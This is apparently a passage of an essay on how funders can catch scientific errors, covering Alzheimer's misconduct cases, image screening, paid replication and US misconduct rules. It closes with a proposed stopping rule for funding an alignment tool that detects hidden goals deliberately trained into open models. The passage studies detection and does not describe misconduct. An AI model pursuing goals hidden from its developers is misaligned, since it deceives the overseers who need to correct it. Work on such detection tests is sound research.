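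Somebody must also decide which ideas count as neglected, and that person may have political aims. In *NIH Director Remarks*, Bhattacharya (2026), the agency's director, says NIH will keep peer review but also weigh the balance of its portfolio and public health needs. This could help an unpopular theory whose proposals score slightly too low, but it also gives officials more discretion, which they could use to punish a theory they dislike. The Incidental Economist's *Comforting speeches won’t cure Alzheimer’s* (2026) argues that Bhattacharya's praise for bold science is inconsistent with what NIH and the administration have done.

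### Catching errors sooner

Finding altered images like those in the Aβ∗56 paper requires people to check published work, whichever theory it supports. Keeping the field open to other theories would not have exposed them.

Journals can screen images for manipulation before publication. The *Journal of Cell Biology* has done so since 2002, and *Science* began using commercial software for it in 2024. An editor still has to examine each flagged paper and ask for the original data, because most papers are sound and even a low error rate flags many of them. If 40 of 1,000 papers contain manipulated images, and a program flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, it will flag 36 manipulated papers and 48 sound ones. Screening works best on copied images, and an image generated from scratch may contain no copied parts to find.

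Checking papers after publication is mostly unpaid, as Matthew Schrag's work on Lesné was. The Swiss programme ERROR offers a better model. It pays reviewers to look for mistakes in published papers, and pays more when the mistakes are serious. Checkers also need legal protection. In 2023 a Harvard professor sued three academics who had published evidence of data tampering in her papers, seeking at least $25 million. A judge dismissed the defamation claims a year later, but the three had needed donations to pay for their defence.

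A funder that pays for replication can require the results to be published, so that failed attempts, like those to find Aβ∗56, don't stay private. Bhattacharya plans to fund replication studies at NIH and build a platform for them. NIH can't repeat everything, so it would gain most by repeating findings that many other projects depend on, before those findings become famous. A failed replication doesn't settle whether the original finding was wrong, because the second team may have made a mistake.

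In 2024 the US government also revised its research misconduct rules, HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct*, for the first time since 2005. The new rules cover allegations that universities receive from January 2026. They probably won't make cases like Lesné's much faster. Universities still investigate their own staff, and the law firm Hinckley Allen notes that the final version dropped proposals for the federal Office of Research Integrity to intervene earlier and more directly.

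The rules also keep a six-year limit on allegations, with an exception if the researcher has continued to use the disputed work. The limit matters in slow fields, since Schrag questioned the 2006 paper almost 16 years after it was published. JD Supra's *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived* says it is still unclear how the exception will work in practice. The rules may help other scientists by making clearer when a university may share details of a confidential case with people who need to know, who can include journal editors.

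### What alignment research already has

Alignment funders already use something close to golden tickets. Regrantors can back a project on their own judgement, as those who launched Timaeus did, and a grant from Coefficient Giving needs approval from almost as few people. Government programmes in Britain and the United States add other decision-makers.

Anthropic and OpenAI also let outside evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators can discover that a safeguard fails in practice, which outsiders could not learn from published papers. But they mainly check a company's models and safety claims, so they are unlikely to ask whether a research agenda still deserves its budget. The company also chooses which evaluators to let in.

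Paid replication would suit AI alignment well, because many experiments on open models take days and cost little. Funders that make a large grant for a new method could also pay to test it against simpler ones, as DeepMind did with sparse autoencoders.

Adversarial collaboration may be harder. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI, and after eight weeks neither side had changed its views much. They disagreed mostly about the distant future, which no experiment could settle soon. Opponents would probably make more progress on a narrower question, such as whether a particular tool finds deception in today's models.

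### A stopping rule for an alignment agenda

Alignment funders don't generally publish the results that would make them stop supporting an agenda. Suppose a funder is paying for a tool that reads a model's internal activity to discover goals its developers never intended. It could publish this rule with the grant:

1. Within two years, an outside team will train 100 versions of an open model, each with a different hidden goal, and keep the goals secret.
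2. Two groups of AI agents will try to identify each goal, with equal time and computing power. One group will have the tool, and the other will use the best simpler methods.
3. If the group with the tool identifies at least ten more goals, the funder will renew the grant for two years and repeat the test on a more capable model.
4. Otherwise the researchers may correct one fault and take one retest within a year. If the tool fails again, the funder will stop paying to develop it.
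5. Anyone may apply for new money later by naming a result that the tool should now achieve and a date for testing it.

The threshold of ten balances the risk of passing a useless tool against the risk of failing a good one. If the simpler methods find half the goals, a useless tool would pass the first test by luck about 9% of the time, while a tool that finds 20 more goals would fail about 6% of the time. Allowing a retest almost eliminates the risk of dropping the good tool, but gives the useless one about a 17% chance of passing at least once. A funder that worries more about wasting money could raise the threshold or refuse the retest.

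Under the fourth condition, researchers can blame a method's failure on something fixable once, as Roche did when it raised the dose of gantenerumab, but they can't do so indefinitely. Under the fifth, supporters can go on believing that the tool will work better on future models, but they can't get funding again until they turn that belief into a prediction somebody can check.

Even a good result would be limited evidence, because goals that a team has deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident, and researchers may tune the tool to the kind of test they expect. Passing would justify two more years of work, but not declaring a powerful model safe based on the tool's results.
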